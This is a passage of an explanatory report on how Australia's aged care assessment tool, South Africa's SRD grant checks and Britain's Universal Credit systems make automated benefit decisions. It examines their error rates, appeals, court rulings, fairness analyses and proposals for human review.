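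Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of older people who received incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, so they are more likely to notice levels that are too low than levels that are too high. The examples can reveal particular faults, as the motor neurone disease cases did, but not how common those faults are.

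### What happened to the review requests

People who disagree with their level have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Liao counts 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The newer total covers about seven months, so the monthly rate was roughly ten times as high. Publicity and the confusion of any new programme may explain some of the increase. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests.

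| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained by the published categories | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Reviewers decided 224 of these cases on the merits (the first two rows) and changed the original decision in 132 of them, or 59%. An agency should look for a common cause when reviewers change more than half of the decisions they consider on the merits. Changed decisions made up 22% of all finalised requests. At the April hearing, officials had reported 24 changed decisions out of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%.

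None of these percentages is the tool's error rate. People who think their level is too low are far more likely to ask for a review than people who are content with their level or received a generous one, so the changed share is higher than it would be in a random sample. But many people with a wrong result never ask, perhaps because they are ill, do not know what level they should have received, or miss the deadline. The 215 people who withdrew could have had strong or weak cases.

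Dividing by all assessments would be just as misleading, because the 132 changed decisions include only errors that somebody challenged and a reviewer accepted before early June. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 a year, there would have been about 117,000 in seven months, and about one in 900 would have been changed.

The figures are even harder to interpret because the law limits what reviewers can change. If they had to apply the same Rules as the original delegate, they could correct a wrong answer but could not replace a level on the grounds that it was clinically unsuitable. An affirmed decision may then mean only that the assessor recorded the answers correctly. The figures would be much more informative if the department published the reason for each change and whether it affected the level or the priority category.

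### The Ombudsman's October report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found the administration of the tool unreasonable and dealt partly with how the tool is explained. EconoTimes reports that public information did not adequately describe how assessment answers produce a result. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", and found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions.

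The department's emails suggest that it could have acted sooner. In October 2025 an official discussing "Rec 17.1", the number of the Royal Commission's recommendation on explanation, review and published algorithms, wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box model. The official was right that people can read rules and regression equations, unlike the millions of weights in a neural network. But the department has not released the equations, so for applicants the algorithm is much like a black box.

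The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year later and 20 days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce assessment results. A good test of whether a release is complete is whether an outsider can apply the published formula to one person's answers and get the same level as the department. If the levels differ, either the release is incomplete or the software contains a mistake.

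The Ombudsman did not need to test the tool's clinical accuracy or estimate how often it was wrong to conclude that officials lacked a necessary safeguard. But without that estimate, it is harder to decide what to do next. Overrides are suited to rare exceptions, such as one case in a thousand, but if officials needed them in one case in five, the formula itself should be repaired.

The government has announced that independent reviewers will examine how the tool sets both levels and priority categories. Their report should reach parliament and the public by the middle of 2027. The reviewers could draw a random sample of assessments and ask several clinicians to judge each one without seeing the tool's result. This would show how much clinicians disagree, which matters because their inconsistency was the reason for the reform. The reviewers could then count how often the tool's result falls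 above or below the clinicians' range, and compare phone interviews with home visits. The sample should include people who never complained, because the review figures leave them out.

### Competing plans for an override

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore overrides, which the Greens, the conservative Coalition and Pocock had sponsored together, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The governing Labor party opposed it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025. It then needed to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. When the Ombudsman reported in late October, the law still did not allow overrides.

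Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised the government would develop its own form of human oversight over the winter. The opposition answered that only legislation could guarantee a human review. Much of the disagreement is about who may intervene and what they may change.

| Plan | Who may act | When | What they may change |
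|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | Qualified assessors | When they believe the tool has understated need or priority | The result |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | When the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The result |
| Government's escalation process | Assessors and delegates | Complex cases in which the level does not seem to match the need | The answers, after which the algorithm runs again |

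The bill gives the power to override a result to the assessor, who conducted the interview and knows most about the case. The Ombudsman would give it to the delegate, who did not conduct the interview but may be better placed to compare cases and resist pressure from a family. As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill covers only results that are too low. This protects applicants from losing money to an assessor's hunch, but it means that every override would add to costs, which helps to explain the government's reluctance. Experiments have had mixed results on whether human overrides make such decisions more accurate.

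Under the escalation process, an assessor who believes the level is wrong, but whose answers were all correct, can get a better result only by changing a correct answer. Some assessors will refuse, and their clients will stay at that level. Others may change an answer, which helps the client but puts false data into the records that the department says it will use to refine the algorithm. If assessors could override the level, they could leave the answers alone and record that they disagreed and why. The department would then have a list of cases in which its formula might be failing.

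The department noted the Ombudsman's recommendation, without accepting it, and pointed to this escalation process. The government also expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. How much it helps will depend on how "exceptional" is defined and whether reviewers may set a different level or only ask for another calculation. Sector leaders told Aged Care Insite that professional judgement should be available in every assessment, because limiting it to outliers excludes people whose results are wrong in ordinary ways, such as being one level too low.

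### Disability budgets that staff could not amend

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, has considered a similar arrangement. Software would generate a person's budget, and staff could accept or reject it but not amend it. Healthed discusses the NDIS alongside aged care and Robodebt as programmes in which computers decide who gets care.

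A power to reject seems stronger than anything an aged care delegate has, because it can stop a bad budget from taking effect, but its usefulness depends on what happens after the rejection. Suppose the software offers a man A$60,000 a year and a planner can see that he also needs a night-time carer. A planner with an override could add the carer and write down why, but one who can only reject the budget has to send the case back, and the same answers will produce the same A$60,000. Meanwhile the man waits, so a planner with a long list of cases has a reason to accept a budget that is nearly right. An agency that chose this design would need to record what happened after each rejection and how long the person went without a new budget.

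On 17 August, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that a bill to change the NDIS, then before the Senate, was expected to pass that week with Coalition support. The bill largely kept the cuts proposed in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, and critics doubted that the states would have alternative services ready in time. Control over a budget formula is especially important when the savings target is this large. If staff cannot amend individual budgets, a small change to one weight could reduce thousands of them at once, and each planner would see only a slightly lower figure. Before each change, an auditor could detect this by running the same past cases through the old and new formulas, and then publish how many people would lose money and how much.

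## Monthly bank checks for South Africa's relief grant

Unlike Australian aged care, South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant has no assessor who speaks to applicants and enters their answers. People apply online, and every month the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) applies fixed rules to the data it holds about them to decide who gets R370 (about US$23). Anyone who loses the grant can appeal, but the appeal repeats the same checks.

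The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for people without work during the pandemic. It now covers adults aged 18 to 59 with "insufficient means" (the threshold is R624 a month). About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

### From a deposit to a refusal

SASSA compares each person's details with government databases, including its own grant records, the state payroll, unemployment insurance, student financial aid and tax records. A match suggests that the person has another source of money.

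The other check uses bank accounts. May describes it in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, drawing on SASSA's contracts with six banks and an interview with Brenton van Vrede, who manages the agency's grant operations. SASSA sends the banks a file of names. The banks add up all the money that entered each person's account in the previous month and report anyone whose total was above R624. SASSA then refuses them that month's grant. Rules from April 2022 gave the banks' result priority if the two checks disagreed.

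Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost her grant this way in January 2023. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. Van Vrede told May that the chance of error is small because the program only sums deposits. The sums may well be right every time, but under the rules eligibility depends on whether a person has the means to live. Total deposits are a poor measure of that, and an auditor who checked only the addition would have judged Sibya's refusal correct.

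She could not have fixed this by submitting a funeral bill on appeal. Applicants have 90 days to appeal online, but the regulations bar any evidence they did not give when they applied, and the application form has no place to upload extra documents. The state's counsel, Herman van Eeden, explained that applicants learn why SASSA refused them and can correct the relevant database before the appeal tribunal checks it again. That helps someone whose old employer never removed them from the unemployment insurance records, but not someone refused because of a deposit, since the deposit stays in the bank's records whatever the explanation.

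### The High Court's ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement of grant recipients and applicants, challenged these rules in court. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala (2025) ruled largely in their favour. He struck down the database check and the bank check. He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he let SASSA keep asking applicants how they support themselves.

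Much of the ruling depends on the meaning of "income". Twala limited it to money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. "Financial support" must also be regular, and it must benefit the recipient, who must have a legal right to it. A loan, a one-off gift or a neighbour's money passing through the account does not count as income or financial support.

For *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) asked people who had failed the bank check what the money in their accounts was. The table groups the 230 answers and compares them with Twala's definitions.

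| What the deposit was | Answers | Means under the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off help, often perhaps from the same household | 109 | No |
| Money held for somebody else | 51 | No |
| Pay for work | 31 | Yes, if regular |
| Gifts, loans and a prize | 16 | No |
| Child support grant or maintenance | 12 | Depends on whom it benefits |
| Other or unclear | 11 | Unclear |

At least 176 of the answers, just over three-quarters, describe money that would not count under the ruling. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members, who sometimes paid into the respondent's account. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the case, and they relied on self-reported finances. Even so, a bank that adds up deposits cannot distinguish the sewing money from a salary.

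Both sides in the case accepted that the government databases were unreliable. Tax data could lag by 18 months, and Van Vrede admitted to May that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been". Howson and colleagues found an average of 13 refusals a month in their sample because of student aid, although no respondent reported receiving such aid. Twala thought it absurd to make poor applicants responsible for updating the state's records.

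He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He dismissed as irrelevant the state's suggestion that rural applicants could borrow a smartphone, perhaps from their chief. He deleted the word "not" from the rule on new evidence in appeals, so that applicants could submit it. The state had already conceded that the appeals process was too narrow.

Twala also found that the government used the checks to keep spending down. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had insufficient means but budgeted for 10.5 million. Treasury denied any hidden purpose. When stricter rules began in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. The government had also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so it is unclear how many people the checks alone removed. At the appeal, the applicants' counsel, Jason Brickhill, argued that a government that wants fewer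 recipients should change the criteria openly.

### What 33% and 99% measure

The government appealed, which suspended the orders, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that Brickhill told the judges that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants and that 99% of appeals fail. Both figures come from one side's lawyer, who attributed the first to "some of the sources".

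The 33% is close to an October 2021 estimate of 35%, which Twala's judgment records among the applicants' arguments. The Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit had learned from officials that the unemployment data were one to two years old. Because people in South Africa move in and out of jobs quickly, the unit estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants. It projected this figure from the age of the data rather than counting investigated cases, and did so before the 2022 rules.

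Brickhill's percentage was also a share of all applicants, while the research unit's was a share of only those who qualified. If 33% of 15 million applicants are wrongly excluded, that is about 5 million people. About 8.5 million were approved and 6.5 million refused, so roughly three out of four refusals would be wrong. Treasury's own figures are broadly consistent with this. It warned the High Court that a narrower definition of income could raise the cost of the grant to R60 billion a year, although the judgment in places describes this sum as the increase rather than the total. If R60 billion is the total, it would pay for about 13.5 million people, 5 million more than now.

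Howson and colleagues report an even higher figure, 71.7%, but it is not a general error rate. They surveyed 900 people below the upper poverty line who had missed the grant in at least one of three months, which excluded anyone SASSA had paid correctly in all three.

The 99% failure rate for appeals is a poor measure of accuracy for another reason. The tribunal applies the same rule to much the same data, so most appeals would fail whether the first decision was right or wrong. If appeals considered fresh evidence, as they ordinarily do, so many failures would suggest that the original decisions were mostly right. Among survey respondents who had applied, 84% had appealed at least once and only 5.3% had ever won, with appeals against bank refusals much less likely to succeed. Brickhill called the failure rate a "massive red flag". It certainly is one for the appeal process, but SASSA cannot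 use it to work out how many of the original refusals were mistakes.

### The state's reply

Van Eeden, who represented SASSA and the Department of Social Development, said about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He defended the monthly checks by arguing that the grant is temporary relief, awarded a month at a time, and needs fast verification. Treasury's counsel, Gilbert Marcus, added that a system this large requires some compromises.

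The judges seemed more concerned about people who could not use the system at all. One asked about applicants "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks at SASSA offices, but Brickhill replied that the agency had only piloted these in some places. He also said the order on office applications covered new applicants and merely gave them another option.

The High Court did not order officials to decide 15 million cases by hand, so the state's warning of paralysis is partly misplaced. But the state has a point about the two checks. Without them, SASSA would have only a grant applicant's declaration and a questionnaire, and Treasury fears it would end up paying almost everyone who applied. As a fallback, the applicants in the case had proposed keeping the bank check if SASSA fixed it, for instance by identifying deposits that were not income. SASSA would have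 had to ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied, but Twala granted the more drastic order instead.

The appeal judges reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, three months after the hearing, according to Damons. The government has meanwhile extended the grant to March 2028, and a permanent income support policy is on hold until the court rules.

### How many officials it would take

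Whether human review is feasible depends on how many cases officials review and how often. The table assumes ten minutes a case and 160 working hours a month for each employee.

| What officials review | Cases a month | Hours a month | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, every month | 15 million | 2.5 million | 15,600 |
| Every decision, once in six months | 2.5 million | 417,000 | 2,600 |
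| Contested refusals only | 1 million | 167,000 | 1,040 |
| A random sample | 2,000 | 333 | 2 |

The state is right that reviewing every case every month is impractical. Ten minutes is barely enough to read a bank statement, let alone phone someone about it, and at half an hour each SASSA would need about 47,000 people. Full review would protect every applicant before any money was lost and catch people who should not be getting the grant. But it would miss those who never managed to apply, and officials working at that pace would probably approve many of the software's mistakes.

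Reviewing each person twice a year instead of monthly would need a sixth of the staff. SASSA already uses a six-month cycle for the bank checks on its other grants. But a mistake in either direction could last six months instead of one. Someone who found a job in the second month might keep the grant until the next check, and someone wrongly refused would need a quick appeal.

People appeal about a million refusals a month, according to Brickhill. If officials reviewed only these, they would spend their time on people who say that the software is wrong. This would work only if reviewers could accept new evidence, and people would still go without the money while they waited unless SASSA paid them in the meantime. Better notices would save time. SASSA explained most refusals in the survey with the code "alternative_income_source_identified". If the notice had given the date and amount of the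 deposit, Sibya could have explained the deposit in one line.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal as a friend of the court (an outside party that offers the judges arguments), asked for "individualised, intelligible reasons" in such cases, not an end to automation. Its legal director, Mark Gaffley, writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but agencies should monitor them.

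More people would appeal if appeals worked. One person interviewed by Howson and colleagues had not bothered because others said that an appeal "doesn't change anything". If all 6.5 million people refused in a month appealed, SASSA would need about 6,800 reviewers, but many people would still not appeal. Howson and colleagues also found that men, people with little internet access and people who had applied on someone else's phone were less likely to appeal.

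### What a sample of 2,000 can reveal

Auditors use a random sample, by contrast, to measure how often the system is wrong. They draw 2,000 decisions from the full list, giving each the same chance of selection. For each one, they ask for bank statements, speak to the applicant and apply the legal definition of income. They then count how many decisions were wrong.

The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the sample size. With p at 0.33 and n at 2,000, the margin is 0.021, so the auditors could report an error rate of between about 31% and 35%. The margin would be almost the same whether the full list held 1 million names or 15 million. Ten minutes a case would be too short for this work, but even at three hours a case, 38 people could check the whole sample in a month.

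About 870 of the 2,000 cases would be refusals and 1,130 approvals, so the audit would also measure how often SASSA pays people who do not qualify, which is Treasury's main concern. Results would be less precise for smaller groups. The margin of error for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample would be about 6.5 percentage points, so a bias audit would need extra cases from that group.

Missing answers could distort the estimated error rate more than chance would. Suppose auditors cannot reach 400 of the 2,000 people because their phone numbers have changed or they have no phone. If 33% of the other 1,600 decisions were wrong, the true figure for the whole sample could be anywhere from 26% to 46%. The auditors would therefore need to visit people as well as send them text messages.

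The sample also leaves out anyone who never applied. Among survey respondents who had never received the grant, a quarter had not applied for it, and on average 70% of those non-applicants qualified in a given month. Auditors would have to survey households to find such people, instead of checking SASSA's files. They would also need to check that approved applicants were paid, since both sides agreed in the High Court that 10% to 15% of approved people went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed teething problems and incorrect bank details. Some applicants also had to pass a facial recognition test, which relies on a learned model, unlike the fixed rules that decide eligibility.

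Checking a sample of cases can reveal a bad rule that SASSA could then change for everyone, although this alone restores no grants outside the sample. For example, if one-off deposits cause many of the errors, the banks could average deposits over three months. Sibya's R1,000 would then count as about R333 a month, well under the threshold, and no official would need to be involved. The woman with the sewing money might still fail because those payments recur, so she would need to explain them to a person.

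### The checks spread to other grants

While the appeal is pending, SASSA is using bank checks more widely. The contracts that May describes run until July 2027 and cover seven other grants, including those for children, older people and people with disabilities. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses Treasury of using budget conditions to force this change on the agency. The Institute is a party to the case, but Damons (2025) also reports in *SASSA expects to save R341-million by tightening screenings* that Treasury added new conditions on how SASSA monitors grants.

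Many more people could be affected, since SASSA (2026) counts about 19.2 million of these grants. People can apply for them in person, which should make it easier to explain a deposit to an official. According to the Parliament of South Africa's *Committee notes grant reviews are necessary*, its social development committee supports the reviews but wants more rural outreach so that people know what the agency expects of them.

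By November 2025 SASSA had ended about 35,000 grants after eligibility reviews and expected to save more than R341 million in the next financial year, a little under R10,000 per grant. The total would be the same even if many of those people still qualified. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred ended grants would help Parliament estimate how much of the saving came from grants ended by mistake.

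## Universal Credit in Britain and the live feed of earnings

South Africa's bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever the money was for. Britain's Universal Credit uses a better measure, the wages that employers report, and recalculates each award every month by fixed rules. About 8.4 million people were on the benefit in January 2026, according to *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also uses a machine-learning model to choose which requests for early payment its staff should check.

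### How a wage changes an award

When employers pay their staff, they report the amounts to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which passes them to DWP through a feed called Real Time Information. DWP's software adds up the wages reported during a claimant's assessment period, a month whose start date depends on the day the person first claimed. It then subtracts 55p for every £1 of wages from the person's maximum award, which covers living costs, children and rent.

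Parents, and people whose health limits their work, can earn a certain amount before the reduction starts. This work allowance is £427 a month for people who get help with housing costs and £710 for most others, according to the government's guide *Universal Credit*.

DWP's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) describes a system that adjusts each award without a separate decision about earnings, and no caseworker approves the new figure. Claimants who dispute the reported wages can ask an official to decide, so human oversight of a single award usually starts when the claimant notices a mistake.

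### When payday falls on a Saturday

Until November 2020 the software counted every wage in the period when it arrived, which caused trouble for people whose payday fell at the end of their assessment period. This example applies the old rule to an invented claimant at current rates. She is a single mother over 25 with one young child, and each month she takes home £1,000 and pays £600 in rent. Under the allowances in *Proposed benefit and pension rates 2026 to 2027*, her maximum award is £424.90 + £303.94 + £600, or £1,328.84. In an ordinary month her award is reduced by 55% of the £573 she earns above the work allowance, so she receives £1,013.69.

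A Universal Credit claimant is paid on the last day of the month, which is also the day each of her assessment periods starts. In October 2026 that day was a Saturday, so her employer paid her on Friday the 30th.

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 30 October | £2,000 | £865.15 | £463.69 |
| 31 October to 29 November | £0 | £0 | £1,328.84 |
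| Total | £2,000 | £865.15 | £1,792.53 |
| Two ordinary months | £2,000 | £630.30 | £2,027.38 |

The first award is £550 below normal and the second is only £315.15 above it, so she loses £234.85, which is 55% of the £427 work allowance. She could use only one allowance against the two wages, and she had no wages in the next period to use the other against.

This could happen often. The 2018 calendar in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) shows four periods without a wage for someone with these dates. Losing four allowances would now cost them about £939 a year.

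The case concerned four working mothers. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, had claimed on 31 August 2017 because the jobcentre told her to apply there and then. Claire Woods's award was £64.91 for a period with two wages and £1,281.19 for one with none. She hesitated to accept a promotion because two of the higher wages in one period would have ended her award for that month. She eventually took secretarial work at a livestock auction that could pay her on a date less likely to put two wages in one period. DWP suggested that the women ask their employers to move payday. Two asked, and their employers refused.

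### Why the court found the refusal irrational

In 2019 the High Court ruled that DWP had misread its own regulations and should have adjusted the figures. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the regulations did require DWP to count wages when they arrived, which meant the software was applying the law correctly. The court read them this way partly because Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation without an official judging which month each payment belonged to.

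The women won on a different argument, that no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for them. Courts rarely accept this argument, but DWP's lawyer conceded that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy purpose. It was predictable from the calendar and affected possibly 85,000 claimants, who had no practical way to avoid it. It also gave people a reason to work less or turn down better jobs, although the benefit was meant to encourage work.

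DWP relied heavily on the cost of changing the software. Neil Couling, the official responsible for the programme, said that the system had already cost £1.3 billion and that adding another calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions more. Another official put the minimum cost of a fix at about £7.35 million. Staff could instead have corrected each case by hand, at about an hour and a half each. For 85,000 people, this would have taken 127,500 hours, or about 66 full-time staff for a year, with more work whenever someone changed jobs. This would have been expensive, but far less so than returning to calculating every award by hand.

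Lady Justice Rose did not accept that it was impossible to program the software to spot two similar wages at the edge of an assessment period and move one. She observed that DWP had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". *Fatally upsetting the computer*, by the legal scholar Meers, takes its title from her phrase and analyses how the automated process conflicted with claimants' lives.

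She also read the planning papers from 2011 and 2012 and found nothing to show that officials had warned the minister about early paydays. The papers did show that when he worried about people manipulating their pay, officials told him the system could prompt an investigation after an unusual change in earnings. DWP never built this prompt, which might have alerted an official to the payday problem early on.

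The ruling was narrow. Lord Justice Underhill accepted that a benefit on this scale needs simple rules and that some people will always do badly under them. An agency can still defend a crude rule by arguing that a specific, predictable fault would be too expensive to fix, but it needs better evidence for this than DWP had.

### What changed, and for whom

From 16 November 2020, *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* allowed DWP to move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period. The government's guide *Universal Credit and earnings* says DWP will "usually" do this automatically for people on monthly pay, and asks them to report an award that looks wrong. The minister Sir Stephen Timms described the same approach in October 2026, in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026).

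DWP estimated that the problem affected less than 1% of working claimants and did not plan a formal review of the amendment. When an MP asked in December 2020 about compensation for earlier losses, the minister explained how DWP would treat wages in future, according to Streetguide's *Universal Credit* (2020).

The exception covers only monthly pay. Someone paid every four weeks still has one period a year with two wages, and someone paid weekly has four periods a year with five. Their awards drop in those months, sometimes to nothing. Every period still contains at least one wage, so they do not lose a work allowance as Johnson did, but they have to budget for the drop.

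### Wrong inputs, wrong rules and wrong calculations

A claimant sees only that the payment is too low. The remedy depends on where the error began.

| Error | Example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | An employer reports £1,500 instead of £150 | The employer, through HMRC, or a DWP official who sets the report aside |
| Wrong rule | Two correctly reported wages count in one period | Ministers, by changing the regulations, sometimes after a court ruling |
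| Wrong calculation | The software still subtracts 63p per £1, the rate in 2020 | DWP's programmers for everyone, or an official for one award |

HMRC tells employers who pay early because of a weekend to report the usual payday anyway. If their employers had done so, the women with a fixed payday might never have had a problem. The rule would still have been faulty, and people whose contracts promised pay on the last working day could still have lost money.

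A claimant can challenge an input by leaving a note in the online journal, the message page of their account, according to Turn2us' *How do I challenge a Universal Credit (UC) decision?* An official may then use other evidence if the employer's report seems wrong, late or missing. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that represented three of the women in the Johnson case, found that the journal itself can hinder challenges. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) criticises the informal style of the messages and the lack of any way to mark one as a formal request to revise a decision. A claimant may believe they have challenged an award when DWP has recorded only a query.

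The available figures on disputes date from January 2016 to February 2018, when DWP passed 10,698 cases to a joint team so that HMRC could check earnings with employers, according to a freedom of information response quoted in *RTI earnings disputes submitted to HMRC by UC claimants since January 2016*. That is about 410 a month, at a time when far fewer people were on the benefit. The count excludes errors that claimants didn't notice and disputes that DWP settled itself.

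Current figures would be more useful if DWP broke them down by employer and date. Many disputes about one employer would suggest bad payroll data, while a rise in disputes across thousands of employers after a month that ended on a Sunday would suggest a bad rule. Calculation errors would be the easiest for an auditor to find, because the auditor could recompute a sample of awards from the same wages.

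### A learned model for advance payments

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first regular payment, and many ask for an advance to cover the gap. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since 2021–22 it has used a model trained on historical claims and fraud referrals to flag risky requests, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. An official reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

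DWP used to suspend payments automatically when its software flagged an account as suspicious. Couling told MPs in January 2024 that the department had dropped this practice after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, the Big Issue reported.

The current design has a sensible precaution against automation bias. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the official sees neither a risk score nor any indication that the model chose the case. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests, including some the model rated low risk, which lets it estimate how much fraud the model misses. It reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as random selection.

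That figure is hard to interpret because the assessment does not give the underlying rates. Officials might be refusing 3% of flagged requests and 1% of randomly selected ones, or 60% and 20%. Almost everyone the model flags would be innocent in the first case, but only 40% would be in the second.

### How the disparities became public

DWP at first withheld the results of a fairness analysis. Its annual report stated that the analysis had raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but the department feared that publishing the results would help fraudsters, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

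The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then used freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence and concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough" to understand the effects of machine learning. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported that DWP promised in response to publish its analysis of bias.

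The fuller assessment followed in July 2025. The table compares how often the model referred each group to an official, and how often the official then refused the advance. A figure of 1 means the same rate as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
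| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People over 65 had a referral ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP treats a disparity as reassuring when the referral and refusal ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. It therefore considered the results for couples good, since the model referred them less often and officials refused them less often. But suppose that officials refuse 30 of every 100 single people referred. From the same number of requests by couples, the model would refer 83 and officials would refuse 6. Needless checks would then affect 77 couples, compared with 70 single people, even though the model found only a fifth as much fraud among couples. DWP's test misses this because it doesn't measure the gap between the two ratios.

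The results for people aged 55 to 65 failed even DWP's test. If officials also refuse 30 of every 100 people referred in the 35–44 group, about 231 people aged 55 to 65 would face a needless check for every 70 people aged 35 to 44. DWP said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, but it found "minimal concerns" about unfair treatment and kept the model running.

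Its best argument is that a wrong referral usually does little harm. When officials approved an advance after a referral, the median delay was one day. That could still mean a day without money for food, and the median does not show how long the longest waits were. It also leaves out people whom officials wrongly refused, because the assessment counts every refusal as a correct referral.

The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but officials refused referrals at about the same rate for both groups. Whether that is fair depends on which definition of fairness an auditor uses, a problem that Amsterdam's designers also faced. When the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP, DWP assured it that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. Leaving out nationality does not prevent a disparity, because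 other information, such as a short history of British addresses, may be closely related to nationality.

The assessment could not test for bias by race, sex or disability, as too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it covered, since reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law. A survey of a random sample of applicants, separate from the benefit claim, might help provide the missing data.

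MPs have continued to ask for numbers. In April 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quoted the Public Accounts Committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, saying that departments need to be open about machine learning to win public trust. In October another MP asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials upheld, and the rates for each protected group. The minister answered that DWP does not use these models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to an official for a payment decision, but the answer gave none of the rates.

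### The 2026 test on case reviews

In November 2026 DWP was testing a model that selects existing claims for Targeted Case Review, while staff made all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews, which look for incorrect payments, began in 2022, and the government has extended them to 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). DWP already used automated data matching to choose cases and assumed that about 30% of reviews would find an error, according to CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review*.

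At that rate, finding 300 incorrect claims takes 1,000 reviews, 700 of them of people whose awards were right. If a model raised the rate to 60%, DWP would need only 500 reviews, 200 of them of people whose awards were right. That is a good reason to try one, but claimants benefit only if DWP then conducts fewer reviews. DWP has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, which gives it a reason to keep the number high.

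Being reviewed can also do much more harm than a day's delay to an advance. In December a disabled woman told Disability News Service that repeated reviews had ruined her life and that DWP knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts (*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit*, 2026). Nothing indicates that the new model selected her, but her case shows why the test should record how often the model picks the same people. It also shows why someone should check for known risks before a review begins, since an official's fair decision at the end cannot undo the distress of going through it.

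DWP could include a random sample here too, as it does for advances, and publish how many errors staff find in the sample and in the cases the model selects. It should count underpayments as well as overpayments, because the official purpose of a review is to make sure people get the right amount, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. If the model is trained only on overpayments, it will tend to miss claimants who are owed money.

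## Health insurance premiums set by predicted income in Kenya

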